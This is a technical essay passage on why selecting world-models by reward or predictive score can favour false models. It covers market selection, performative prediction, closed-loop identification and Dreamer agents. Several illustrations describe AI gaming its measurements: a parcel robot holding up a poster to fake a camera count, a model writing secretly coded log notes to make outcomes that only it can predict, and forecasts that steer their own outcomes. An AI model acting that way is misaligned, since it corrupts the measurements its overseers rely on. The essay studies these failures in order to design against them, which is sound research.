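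But a less accurate bettor can win by saving more. If the bettor at 0.7 spends 10% of their wealth each round and the bettor at 0.5 spends 2%, the second gains $\ln(0.98/0.90) \approx 0.085$ nats a round on the first from saving. This slightly exceeds the 0.082 nats lost through worse forecasts, so the second bettor eventually holds nearly all the wealth.

In an incomplete market, false beliefs can themselves make a trader save more. Suppose there is only one asset to invest in. An optimist who overestimates its return might save 97% of their wealth each year, while an accurate trader saves 95%. They earn the same return on each dollar, because neither can bet on the point they disagree about. If they start with equal wealth, the optimist is about eight times as rich as the accurate trader after 100 years. Blume and Easley give an example in which traders with false beliefs drive out accurate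 ones in a similar way.

A selector using betting to compare world-models can avoid the first problem by giving every model the same rule for staking and spending. Avoiding the second requires bets on the specific events the models disagree about. For example, if nobody offers a bet on what is in the bin, a trader can't profit from being right about it.

### An agent that can reach many goals

Most agents don't place bets, but they may have to pursue many different goals with one understanding of the world. A single goal reveals very little of that understanding. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider someone who initially regards every possible environment as equally likely and then learns which policy earns the most reward. If the environment has $n$ states and $m$ actions, they gain exactly $n \log_2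 m$ bits of information about it, whatever the reward function, as long as some states are worth more than others. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 20 bits about a world that takes 360 numbers to describe, because the policy only specifies which of the four actions is best in each state.

Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, prove that an agent competent at enough multi-step goals must contain an accurate model of its environment, which anyone can extract by watching its choices. A longer version of the paper, *General agents contain world models*, sets out the assumptions:

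- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the true state and doesn't choose at random.
- For every goal made of up to $n$ successive sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible.

The proof uses goals that amount to bets. At the junction, the right-hand corridor leads to the open bay with probability 0.9, but the false model puts the probability at 0.3. The robot must go down that corridor ten times, and its first move commits it to reaching the open bay either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times.

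| $r$ | Real chance of "at most $r$" | Real chance of "more than $r$" | Choice with the true model | Choice with the false model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 1.000 | More than 2 | More than 2 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.998 | More than 5 | At most 5 |
| 8 | 0.264 | 0.736 | More than 8 | At most 8 |
| 9 | 0.651 | 0.349 | At most 9 | At most 9 |

With the true model, the robot switches to "at most" when $r$ reaches 9. A perfect agent switches there only if the real probability is between about 0.84 and 0.93, so an observer can infer that range from the switch. With the false model, the robot switches at 3, and at $r = 5$ it fails almost every time. Goals that involve the right-hand corridor immediately expose an error that ordinary unloading never exposed.

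In general, if $p$ is the true probability of a transition, the extracted estimate $\hat p$ satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $p = 0.9$ and $n = 100$, a perfect agent's model is within 0.043 of the true probability. The model of an agent that succeeds only half as often as possible is within 0.060. For rare events, the error can be large relative to the true probability. If $p$ is 0.001, the bound for the perfect agent is about 0.0045, so its model might assign the event zero probability or five times its true probability.

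The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that we can infer nothing certain about the size of any transition probability from the choices of an agent that is perfect at next-step goals. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, much as the robot in the yard only has to know whether the chance of rain is above $c$.

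They also tested the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so it didn't meet the theorem's conditions. The average error of the extracted model still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agent mastered longer goals. Good average performance may therefore be enough. Nayebi has since proved a bound of this kind for average regret, and it also covers agents that choose at random.

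### Replies to the theorem

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no realistic agent is equally competent at everything. They consider agents that choose actions using only the current state and the goal. If such an agent is less than perfect, for any $\delta$ below 1 it will break the bound on some sufficiently long goal. So we can't always get a more accurate model by assuming the same failure rate for ever longer goals. The theorem still holds, because it fixes the maximum goal length $n$ in advance.

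Their alternative is to test one transition at a time, using only goals whose best success rate depends on that transition. For a failure rate below one half, the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,p(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.9$, $n = 100$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this gives 0.017, compared with 0.045 from the original bound. The result holds even if the agent performs very badly elsewhere. However, the algorithm needs a transition's true probability to decide whether to certify the agent's knowledge of it, so it can only check what the agent knows about environments that someone else already understands. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) also argue for partial models in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, and prove that agents able to carry out intentions expressed in language must have them.

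*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and agents that can't see the true state. The failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two goals always achieves at least half the best success rate, and its choices reveal nothing. For agents that don't randomise, the paper also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Each needs only two alternatives, such as "the next transition leads to the open bay" and "the next five all lead elsewhere", and the error shrinks faster, in proportion to $\log n / n$.

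Cifuentes points out that the extension to hidden states depends on the goals being about the real states of the world, which means an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. If the goals were only about what the agent observes, it could achieve them perfectly without knowing anything about the world beyond its observations. In the extreme case, where every state looks the same to the agent, it would have nothing to learn. The parcel robot, for example, would need the goal "put ten parcels in the bin" rather than "make the camera report ten".

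### Does fitness beat truth?

Evolution also selects by reward, and some cognitive scientists argue that it has made our perceptions inaccurate. Donald Hoffman and colleagues compare perception to a computer desktop, whose icons are useful but look nothing like the circuits they stand for. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* supports this view with a theorem showing that a strategy that maximises expected payoff does consistently better than one that first estimates the true state of the world. The advantage grows with the number of different perceptions available.

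The theorem compares payoff-maximising with a weak form of truth-seeking, which picks the most probable state of the world and acts as if it were certain. Suppose a berry is safe with probability 0.6, and eating it has a payoff of 1 if it is safe and -10 if it is poisonous. The truth-seeker concludes that the berry is safe, eats it, and loses 3.4 on average. The payoff-maximiser leaves it alone, but so would an animal that accurately believed there was a 40% chance of poison. The theorem is therefore a good argument against ignoring uncertainty, but a much weaker one against world-models that predict accurate probabilities.

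Hoffman's argument is stronger when an animal can't distinguish everything. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a frog whose eggs survive best in moderately salty water. Pools that are too fresh and pools that are too salty are equally bad for the eggs, so a frog that sees them as identical loses nothing. But if the frog also eats fly larvae, which are most nutritious in fresh water, it has a reason to tell the two kinds of pool apart.

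Suppose eight pools have salinities from 1 to 8. In order of increasing salinity, the shares of eggs that hatch in them are 10, 30, 60, 90, 90, 60, 30 and 10%, and their food is worth 80, 70 and so on down to 10. The frog can distinguish only four groups of pools, and for each goal it picks a random pool from the best group.

| How the frog groups the pools | Eggs that hatch | Food |
|---|---|---|
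| By salinity: 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | 75% | 75 |
| By egg survival: 1 and 8, 2 and 7, 3 and 6, 4 and 5 | 90% | 45 |
| For both goals: 1, 2–3, 4–5, 6–8 | 90% | 80 |

If only eggs matter, grouping the pools by egg survival is best. If food matters too, grouping by salinity is better than grouping by egg survival, but a scheme designed for exactly these two goals is better still. So two goals aren't enough to make the most faithful grouping the fittest. But each further goal may require the frog to single out another pool, and a frog that needed each of the eight pools for something would have to tell them all apart.

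In evolutionary simulations by Berke and colleagues, the difference between the fittest perceptual systems and truthful ones gradually disappeared as the number of independent goals increased. Their argument also assumes that perception doesn't change with the goal. A stick looks the same whether we want to burn it or fight with it. This matters because a frog that could switch to a different way of seeing for each goal would never need a truthful one.

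The same applies to a selector of world-models. If engineers choose a separate model for each task, each model can contain errors that help with its own task. Such an error is likely to hurt performance on another task if one model has to serve for all of them.

### Rewarding the prediction itself

Engineers can also make accuracy the reward. *RLVR-World* (2025) does this with world-models built on language models and video generators. Given a state and an action, the model predicts the next state and receives a reward based on how well its prediction matches the real one. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to increase this reward.

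Whether this leads to accurate probabilities depends on how success is measured. Suppose the reward is 1 for predicting the right state and 0 otherwise, and the left-hand corridor leads to the open bay 80% of the time and the blocked bay 20% of the time. A model that predicts each bay at those rates is right in $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of cases. A model that always predicts the open bay is right in 80%, so it gets more reward by ignoring the risk. Grünwald and Dawid use this kind of reward as an example of a decision that depends only on the most probable outcome. To reward the true probabilities, engineers would have to ask the model for a probability and base the reward on its log or Brier score.

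Unlike Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent, a model that only predicts has no way to make the next state easier to predict.

### Outcomes the agent can change

All these methods need an outcome, or at least a transition probability, that the agent can't alter. In Nayebi's bets, for example, the agent's choice of bet doesn't affect the environment. The methods also need a way of measuring success that the agent can't fool.

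Suppose the market's tickets pay out if the camera above the bin reports that it is full. One bettor gives this a probability of 0.95 and holds up the poster every round. Another knows that the bin is nearly empty and gives the same report a probability of 0.10. If they start with equal wealth, the ratio of the first bettor's wealth to the second's grows by a factor of 9.5 each round and is over 850 to one after three rounds. The market has selected the better forecast of the camera's report, but its price, read as the probability that the bin is full, is now close to 0.95 even though the bin is nearly empty.

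More goals wouldn't solve this problem. With a set of posters showing every number of parcels from 0 to 10, the robot could achieve any goal that the engineers define by the camera's count without learning anything about its gripper. If the engineers measured the parcels with a scale that the robot can't reach, the posters would be useless. But if the robot were rewarded only for guessing whether the bin was more than half full, a model that gave this a probability of 0.51 would still get the same reward as one that gave it 0.99.

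## What goes wrong when a model is scored on data its own policy produced?

A poster in front of the parcel robot's camera raises the count, but it also makes the camera frames easy to predict. Suppose engineers stop selecting models by reward and instead run the robot on each model in turn, giving the model a log score for how well it predicts the frames that arrive. The deluded model's policy holds up the poster, so every frame shows the same picture, while the true model's policy handles parcels of many shapes and colours.

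| World-model | What the camera shows | Probability given to each frame | Total log score over 20 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Varied parcels | 0.6 | −10.2 |
| Deluded | The poster | 0.99 | −0.2 |

The deluded model scores 10 nats higher. A selector who mistook this gap for a log Bayes factor would favour the deluded model by about 22,000 to one. But the true model would also have given the poster frames a probability of 0.99 if its policy had produced any, so it is no worse at predicting them.

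The proof that the log score is proper compares forecasts of the same outcomes. Here each policy $\pi$ leads to its own true probabilities, $p_\pi$, and the expected loss of a model that forecasts $q$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[-\ln q] = H(p_\pi) + D(p_\pi\,\|\,q),$$

where $D$ is the loss due to the model's errors and $H$, the entropy, is the loss that even a perfect forecaster would suffer. If both models forecast their own frames as well as possible, $D$ is zero for both, and the whole gap comes from $H$. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent made its data predictable because prediction was its goal, but this robot's planner is only after parcels. The preference for predictable data comes from the selector.

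### Mistakes the robot stops testing

Even without a poster, a robot can get stuck with a false model. Suppose it can lift parcels with a suction cup, which works 60% of the time, or a claw, which works 80% of the time. The selector has two models that are both right about the cup, but the true model gives the claw an 80% chance of success and the false one gives it 30%.

The robot tries the claw first and drops the parcel, which happens one time in five. The true model gave this failure a probability of 0.2 and the false model gave it 0.7, so the false model leads by $\ln(0.7/0.2) = 1.25$ nats. The selector adopts the false model, and the planner switches to the cup. From then on, both models make the same predictions about everything the robot does. After a thousand more attempts, the false model still leads by 1.25 nats, and the robot lifts 60% of its parcels instead of 80%.

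Control theorists call this the closed-loop identification problem. *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (Mete, Singh and colleagues, 2020) traces its history. In 1974, Mandl showed that maximum likelihood finds the true model if every two candidates make different predictions for every action in every state. The two models above make the same prediction about the cup, so they fail this condition. In 1979, Borkar and Varaiya showed that without it, the estimates settle on a model that is right about the actions the robot ends up taking but may be wrong about everything else.

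Kumar and Becker noticed in 1982 that the remaining error has a direction. If learning settles on model $M$, then

$$V_M(\pi_M) = V(\pi_M) \le V(\pi_T),$$

where $V$ is now the average reward per step. The equality holds because $M$ is right about its own policy, and the inequality is the no-advantage result. So the best reward that $M$ predicts can't exceed the best reward really available. In the example, the false model predicts at most 0.6, while the robot could get 0.8. As at the junction, the errors that last are the pessimistic ones.

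Their cure is to give a bonus to models that predict more reward. At time $t$, the selector keeps the model that maximises

$$\alpha(t)\,\max_\pi V_M(\pi) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \ln M(o_{\tau+1} \mid h_\tau, a_\tau),$$

with $\alpha(t) \to 0$ and $t\,\alpha(t) \to \infty$. The second condition makes the total bonus grow without limit, so that it eventually outweighs any fixed lead that came from bad luck. The first makes it grow more slowly than the evidence against a model that keeps making wrong predictions.

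For example, $\alpha(t) = 1/\sqrt{t}$ meets both conditions. Multiplying the formula by $t$ gives a total bonus of $\sqrt{t}$ times the predicted reward. The true model's bonus is larger by $0.2\sqrt{t}$, which passes 1.25 nats after about 40 attempts. The robot then returns to the claw, and each attempt with it favours the true model by 0.53 nats on average. If $\alpha$ stayed at 1, the selector could end up with a model that gives the claw a 95% chance. Compared with the true model, that model would gain 0.15 per attempt from the bonus and lose only 0.14 from its worse predictions.

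Predicted reward fails as the only test of a model, but giving it a small weight that shrinks over time can correct a bias in choosing models by accuracy. Kumar and Becker proved that with this correction the robot's average reward approaches the best possible. The model only has to be accurate about the policy that earns that reward, so if the robot ends up always using the claw, its model can still underrate the cup.

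Mete and colleagues later proved that the total reward lost while learning grows only with the logarithm of time. Their proof covers worlds with finitely many states. The required size of the bonus depends on the gap between the best and second-best policies, and engineers rarely know that gap.

In *Optimistic World Models*, Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026) adapted the bonus to large neural networks. They started with DreamerV3, an agent that trains inside its own world-model, and added a term to the model's training that makes it slightly more likely to generate transitions with better-than-expected results. They tested this on 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play for each. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human scores 100%, the average rose from 97% to 153%.

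That average is misleading, because two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for nearly all of the increase. In Krull, the median result fell, so a few very high scores must have raised the mean. Across all 26 games, the new version had a higher mean score in 14 and a lower one in 11. It helped on some tasks where rewards are rare, such as swinging up a pole with no reward until it is nearly upright. The team kept $\alpha$ fixed at 0.0001, so Kumar and Becker's guarantee doesn't apply. A value of 0.1 badly hurt performance. The results are game scores, so we can't tell from them whether the bonus made the models more accurate.

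### A worse model that creates its own evidence

In the claw example, the false model survived because nobody tested it. A model can also survive repeated tests if acting on it changes the world to fit its predictions. Cho and Kasa (2016), in *Gresham's Law of Model Averaging*, found such a case in a standard model of asset prices. The price depends on the current dividend $z_t$ and on a policymaker's forecast of the next price:

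$$p_t = \delta z_t + b\,\hat p_{t+1} + \text{noise},$$

where $\delta$ and $b$ are constants and $b$ is a little below 1.

The policymaker averages two models, weighting them by Bayes' rule. Both treat the price as a multiple of the dividend. The constant model assumes this multiple is fixed and learns it from the whole record. The drifting model assumes it changes gradually over time, so it relies more on recent prices. The world's parameters are in fact constant, and the constant model would learn the right multiple if it were used alone.

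Suppose it has done so, while the drifting model's estimate is currently too high by $x$. If the drifting model has weight $w$, the policymaker's forecast is too high as well, which raises the actual multiple by $kwx$. Here $k$ is $b$ times the share of today's dividend that carries over to the next period. The constant model is now off by $kwx$ and the drifting model by $(1-kw)x$, so the drifting model is more accurate whenever

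$$w > \frac{1}{2k}.$$

With Cho and Kasa's values, $k$ is about 0.95 and the threshold is 0.53. When the drifting model has a weight of 0.9, the price moves 86% of the way towards that model's mistake. At a weight of 0.1, the price moves only 10% of the way, and the constant model predicts better. The dominant model therefore tends to keep predicting better than its rival.

The drifting model has an advantage in the long run because it adapts faster. A rare run of shocks can push the constant model's estimate off course, and the drifting model can then gain enough weight to pass the threshold. Cho and Kasa prove that the drifting model holds almost all the weight almost all the time if the drift it assumes is small enough, however little weight it started with. They named the result after Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. Once the drifting model dominates, it does predict better,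 so Bayes' rule weights the forecasts correctly, but prices swing more than necessary.

This long-run result can take a very long time to appear, though. Cho and Kasa ran 10,000 simulations of 2,000 periods each, starting from equal weights. When the drifting model assumed a fairly large drift, it dominated about 60% of the time, and its dominance made prices 93% more volatile. When the assumed drift variance was one-fiftieth as large, the model dominated more than 80% of the time but raised volatility by only 13%.

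Cho and Kasa suggest testing the model in use against a fixed statistical standard, instead of against its rivals, and replacing it only if it fails. In their simulations of this method, the policymaker used the constant model most of the time, but the theory predicts an even split between the two models as the assumed drift shrinks towards zero. A selector using this method may also keep an adequate model when a better one is available.

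### Making the world harder for rivals to predict

Both models in Cho and Kasa's market forecast the same series of prices. When models share data like this, showing them an unchanging picture, such as a poster, gives no model an advantage, because they can all predict it equally easily. But a model can still gain by causing events that only it can predict.

Suppose a warehouse forecasts which of ten bays the next lorry will use. It averages many models by Bayes' rule, and each model is a program that can also write notes in a log. The staff read these notes and sometimes follow them.

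| Note in the log | Writer's probability for the bay used | Rivals' probability | Writer's log score | Writer's gain on each rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.22 | 0 |
| "Always use bay 1" | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0 |
| A bay chosen by a secret code | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.36 | 1.95 |

The second note improves every model's forecasts, so Bayes' rule gives its writer no extra weight. The third makes every model's forecasts worse, including the writer's, but multiplies the writer's odds by seven with each lorry. If the writer starts with a weight of one in a thousand, it has about 94% of the weight after five lorries. The combined forecast then scores about −0.4 per lorry, down from −0.22.

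Evolution can work in the same way. A gene that poisons the air will spread if it harms its carriers slightly less than it harms everyone else, even if the population shrinks to extinction. This requires no planning by the gene or the model, as long as selection depends on doing better than rivals.

This is a thought experiment, and the problem arises only if one of the candidates writes such notes, the staff follow them, and no rival can work out the code. Even without the log, a forecast can have the same effect if people act on it. The problem can't arise on a fixed record of past deliveries, because no note can change which bay a lorry has already used.

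### Forecasts that change their outcome

When a navigation app recommends the fastest route, so many drivers can take it that it becomes slow (*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026). *Performative Prediction* (2020) introduced the term in its title for forecasts that influence what they predict. If $p$ is the published forecast and $f(p)$ is the true probability once people have reacted to it, the forecast is accurate only if $f(p) = p$, which makes $p$ a fixed point of $f$.

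Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high forecast withdraw their money. The probability of a run is

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9),$$

so forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all accurate. We can work out how each would do under the Brier score.

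| Published forecast of a run | True probability after publication | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.090 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.240 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

The forecast with the best score is wrong and nearly guarantees a bank run. The log score penalises certainty more heavily, but its best forecast is still about 0.97, which leads to a run with a probability of 0.94. Both scores are better when the outcome is close to certain, and the newspaper's forecast can make it so.

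Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on how people react, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never accurate, apart from forecasts that rule out some outcome. In their simulations of 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast's probabilities and the true ones averaged 0.10. For yes-or-no events, they found proper scores that make the error as small as we like, but only by making accuracy vastly more important at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can do this. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that strictly proper scores can reward manipulation, and built a simple class of scores that avoids it in a model with audits.

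Repeated retraining avoids the incentive to manipulate outcomes. The newspaper publishes a forecast, observes how often runs follow, publishes that frequency as its next forecast, and repeats. Each forecast is fitted to outcomes that have already happened, so it gets no credit for influencing later ones. *Performative Prediction* proves that this process converges if the training loss is well behaved and the data don't react too strongly to the model. In the bank example, a first forecast of 0.5 leads to 0.1, while a first forecast of 0.7 leads to 0.9. Both final forecasts are accurate, but the second is a disaster for the bank. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) concludes more generally that accurate prediction remains possible when predictions shape events, but that the resulting predictions are often undesirable.

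A world-model avoids part of this problem because it forecasts what will follow each action. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that if a forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of action, there is exactly one correct forecast for each action. But a false forecast can still score better by changing which action the robot takes. To adapt one of the paper's examples, suppose a robot can lift parcels with a magnet, which works 50% of the time, or a hook, which works 25% of the time. It uses whichever tool its model rates higher.

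| World-model | Forecast for the magnet | Forecast for the hook | Tool used | Parcels lifted | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.5 | 0.25 | Magnet | 50% | 0.25 |
| False | 0.2 | 0.25 | Hook | 25% | 0.19 |

The false model scores better because the hook's failures are easier to predict than the magnet's results. The robot doesn't use the magnet, so the false model's mistake about it never lowers its score. Selection by reward would have kept the true model.

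Boeken and colleagues combine the two criteria by adding a strictly proper score to the reward a model's chosen action brings. They keep the proper score small enough that it can't outweigh the difference in reward between any two actions. If a successful lift earns 1 and the proper score is 0.2 × (1 − Brier score), the true model gets 0.65 and the false one 0.41. The engineers need to know the smallest difference in reward between actions in advance, and they need a reward the robot can't fake. The combined score still doesn't check forecasts about tools the robot leaves unused.

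### Grading models on data they didn't steer

The simplest protection is to score every model on the same observations. If the engineers pool the 20 poster frames with the 20 parcel frames, the true and deluded models both score −10.4, provided each predicts the other's frames as accurately as its own. This removes the deluded model's advantage, but the engineers still need readings from the scale under the bin to tell which model is right.

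Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2020), in *Competing AI*, simulated companies whose predictors learned only from the customers who chose them. Customers tended to choose whichever predictor was right about them. In one simulation, four neural networks learned to recognise five hand postures, and each became good at one or two postures and poor at the rest. When the winning company received data from a random customer instead, the predictors were more accurate over the whole population. A company that measured accuracy only among its own customers would miss its predictor's lower accuracy over the whole population.

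Scoring all the models on the same data isn't enough in the lorry and asset-price examples, where they already face the same events. Engineers would need data that none of the candidate models influenced, such as records from before any of the models were used. But old records may contain nothing about the actions that a new model would lead to.

Engineers can get data about those actions by having the robot choose some of them at random. Suppose the robot uses the hook, its preferred tool, 90% of the time and the other tool 10% of the time. 90% of the false model's grade still comes from the hook, which is easy to predict, so the engineers also have to divide each score by the probability with which the robot chose that tool. Both tools then count equally.

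| How the engineers average the Brier scores | True model | False model |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt counts equally | 0.244 | 0.203 |
| Each score divided by the probability of the tool used | 0.438 | 0.528 |

Lower grades are better, so the weighting puts the true model ahead. With the true model, the robot lifts about 5% fewer parcels because of the random choices. Making these choices rarer reduces the loss but makes the grades less reliable, since an action taken 1% of the time has to be given 100 times the weight. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, adds that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, and may not know the exact probabilities of their own choices. Engineers can apply the same weights to old records if they know how the robot chose its actions. If it never used the magnet, no weighting can make up for the missing data.

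Boeken and colleagues propose another correction, which removes the reward for choosing predictable situations. For a tool with $n$ attempts, a success rate of $\hat p$ and a forecast of $q$, they estimate the model's error as

$$(\hat p - q)^2 - \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}.$$

The second term corrects for luck in the observed success rate. On average, the result is the squared error of the forecast, however unpredictable the tool is. The method needs at least two attempts with each tool used, but the engineers don't need to know how the robot chose. However, when each model controls the robot, the method only makes the two models tie, because each is right about the tool it uses, and it still doesn't penalize the false forecast for the magnet.

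A forecast that nobody acts on can't affect the outcome. The newspaper could withhold its forecast on randomly chosen days and score only those days. An ordinary proper score would then reward the true probability of a run on a day without a published forecast. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) defines a similar baseline, a prediction of what would happen if nobody deployed the system. But publishing such a forecast can make it wrong. If the probability of a run without a published forecast were 0.3, publishing 0.3 would lower the probability to about 0.25. With a robot, engineers can score every candidate model's forecasts while a fixed policy that doesn't use them controls the arm, but they learn nothing about actions that policy never takes.

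If people need to act on the forecasts, Hudson suggests scoring forecasters against each other. Each forecaster receives its own proper score minus the average score of its rivals on the same outcome. Steering the decision-maker towards an action with an easily predicted outcome then brings no advantage, because the rivals can predict that outcome just as easily. In an experiment with eight actions and eight outcomes, ordinary training led a model to steer the decision-maker towards predictable actions, and its accuracy across all the actions rose early on and then fell. Under Hudson's method, accuracy kept improving, and the decision-maker got better results.

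The theory behind this assumes that all the forecasters have the same information. If one of them has a secret code for the lorries, scoring it against its rivals rewards it for using the code. Hudson tested models that disagreed with each other, created by randomly switching off parts of a single network, and they stayed honest. But models made from one network share most of their information, so the test is weak evidence about forecasters with private information.

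## Does separating prediction from reward protect accuracy?

Engineers could try to keep reward out of the world-model. In a separated design, the world-model learns only from its prediction errors, a second part uses reward to learn which situations are valuable, and a planner uses both to choose actions. If the parcel robot received a reward of 10 for holding up the poster, the second part might learn to value posters, but the reward wouldn't push the world-model towards predicting a full bin.

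In a neural network, engineers enforce this separation by blocking gradients. A gradient shows how to adjust each parameter slightly to reduce an error. If errors about reward produce no gradient for the world-model's parameters, training on reward can't change them.

### Adding reward after the predictor

MuZero does not separate prediction from reward, since its model learns only from rewards, returns and the moves its search selected. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) describes the opposite extreme, a model trained on recordings of observations and actions without rewards. Its planner works like the one in Singh's tests and receives an image of the goal only when it is time to act.

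The Dreamer agents, which practise inside their own world-models, lie in between. Their earlier versions learn to reconstruct what they observe and to predict reward at the same time. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) reports that blocking the reward gradients raised scores on 15 tasks, lowered them on 22 and left them tied on 18. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, blocked each signal in turn in a later version, DreamerV3, and found that its performance depended mostly on reconstruction. Reward therefore had a minor influence and helped slightly more often than it hurt, though both tests measured scores and not the accuracy of the models.

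Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, separated the two further in Dreamer 4. This agent learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without touching the game during training:

1. The world-model learns to predict video from earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions.
2. The engineers add parts that predict the reward for a given task and the action a human would take. These parts can read the world-model's internal state, but the world-model can't read theirs, so its predictions don't depend on which task the agent is pursuing.
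3. The engineers freeze the world-model. The agent practises inside it, and reinforcement learning changes only the parts that choose actions and estimate their value.

The separation isn't complete, because errors about reward still adjust the network that all the parts share in step 2. During that step, the engineers also keep training that network on video to preserve what it has learned.

The team also didn't train the world-model's predictions on the half of the step 2 recordings that show players completing a task, "to avoid optimistic generations". For example, if the parcel robot's gripper succeeds in 70% of attempts, and engineers train its model on an equal mix of ordinary attempts and successful ones, the model will learn a success rate of 85%. It would be too optimistic even though it learned only from prediction error.

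A person playing inside Dreamer 4's world-model completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall, compared with 5 in the best earlier model tested. In the real game, the agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long episodes and found a diamond in 0.7%. So a model can become accurate enough for an agent to practise in without reward guiding the model from the start. But the comparisons are with other video models and with agents that imitate humans, so they don't show how much separating prediction from reward contributed.

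Engineers can also separate prediction from reward after deployment. In *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026), reward helps to shape the model in simulation, but the deployed robot updates only its predictions of how one state leads to the next. Leaving the encodings unchanged helps because the reward predictor was trained on them. If their meaning changed, the predictor could start to predict high reward for the wrong states, as in Everitt and colleagues' example of the swapped models.

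### Why learning to act might need a protected layer

Abram Demski (2019) argues in *The Credit Assignment Problem* that this structure may be unavoidable. Suppose the parcel robot's model gives its claw a 60% chance of lifting the next parcel, and the claw lifts it. A higher probability would have been better, so the training procedure can adjust the model in that direction. But if the robot earns 8 for an hour's work, that number isn't enough to determine whether 8 is good, which of the hour's actions earned it, or what the robot would have earned with its suction cup.

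Many reinforcement learning methods deal with this by learning to predict future reward. If the prediction rises after an action, the action was probably a good one. These methods use the predictions to judge actions, so the predictions need to be trustworthy. If rewarded actions could change the predictions, part of the system might earn credit by distorting them, much as parasitic rules could in Holland's bucket brigade. Demski concludes that we seem to need an "incorruptible" predictive layer, but describes this part of the argument as intuitive and conjectural.

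For a world-model, prediction and action differ less than the argument implies, because predictions about untried actions are also not checked against outcomes. The robot that gave up on its claw kept a false model for this reason.

Some methods, such as REINFORCE, which Africa and Ting used on their language models, learn to act without a predictive layer. If the robot tries the claw and the cup equally often, and the claw lifts 80% of parcels while the cup lifts 60%, the claw earns a third more reward, so REINFORCE gradually learns to favour it. Demski accepts that such methods work, but points out that their feedback is much noisier and that they need similar situations to recur.

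The argument doesn't apply to a selector that runs whole models and keeps the one with the highest return, as Bansal and colleagues did with their drone. Each run gets one score, so there is no need to divide the credit among its parts. Evolution similarly selects whole organisms by their reproductive success, but an animal can't learn from that score during its own life.

Demski also has doubts about the conclusion. A layer cut off from reward gets no signal that the bin matters more than the corridor lights, so it may waste capacity on the lights. If engineers use reward to set the layer's priorities, they risk the corruption that the separation was meant to prevent. Proper scoring rules partly solve this problem, because true probabilities still get the best expected score if engineers use reward to set each situation's weight in advance. However, some weights could be so low that the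 model learns almost nothing about those situations.

The other doubt is whether such an agent would endorse its own design, in which one part pursues accuracy and another pursues reward. If the agent could rebuild itself to pursue only reward, it might remove the protected layer and lose the structure that had let it learn how to act. Demski finds this a strange result for a theory of agents that pursue their goals by every available means. It is less strange if the agent was only meant to optimise some of the things it can affect.

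### Motivated reasoning

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks the human brain separates prediction from reward. In *Valence & Beliefs* (2023), he describes a world-model that learns by predicting the next sensory input, and a separate system that learns from reward which thoughts and plans to pursue. This would explain why people don't spend all day opening their wallets in the hope of finding more cash. Seeing an empty wallet corrects the prediction that it holds money, however much they want it to.

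But reward also influences what people look at. Someone who wants to believe that a political group is violent can search for news about its violence and read the first 50 stories. The world-model then learns in the normal way from a biased sample. Byrnes expects less self-deception where a false belief soon hurts the person who holds it. For example, few people deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they would get wet if they were wrong.

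Scott Alexander (2022) suggests in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* that reward sometimes trains beliefs as well as actions. Seeing a lion is unpleasant, so if reward trained your visual system, you would learn not to recognise lions. Vision must therefore have some protection from this kind of training. But turning your head towards a yellowish blob and checking whether you are behind on your taxes are both actions, so reward can teach people not to do them. Alexander speculates that the brain handles novel subjects such as politics partly with systems that reward can train, which would strengthen comfortable beliefs.

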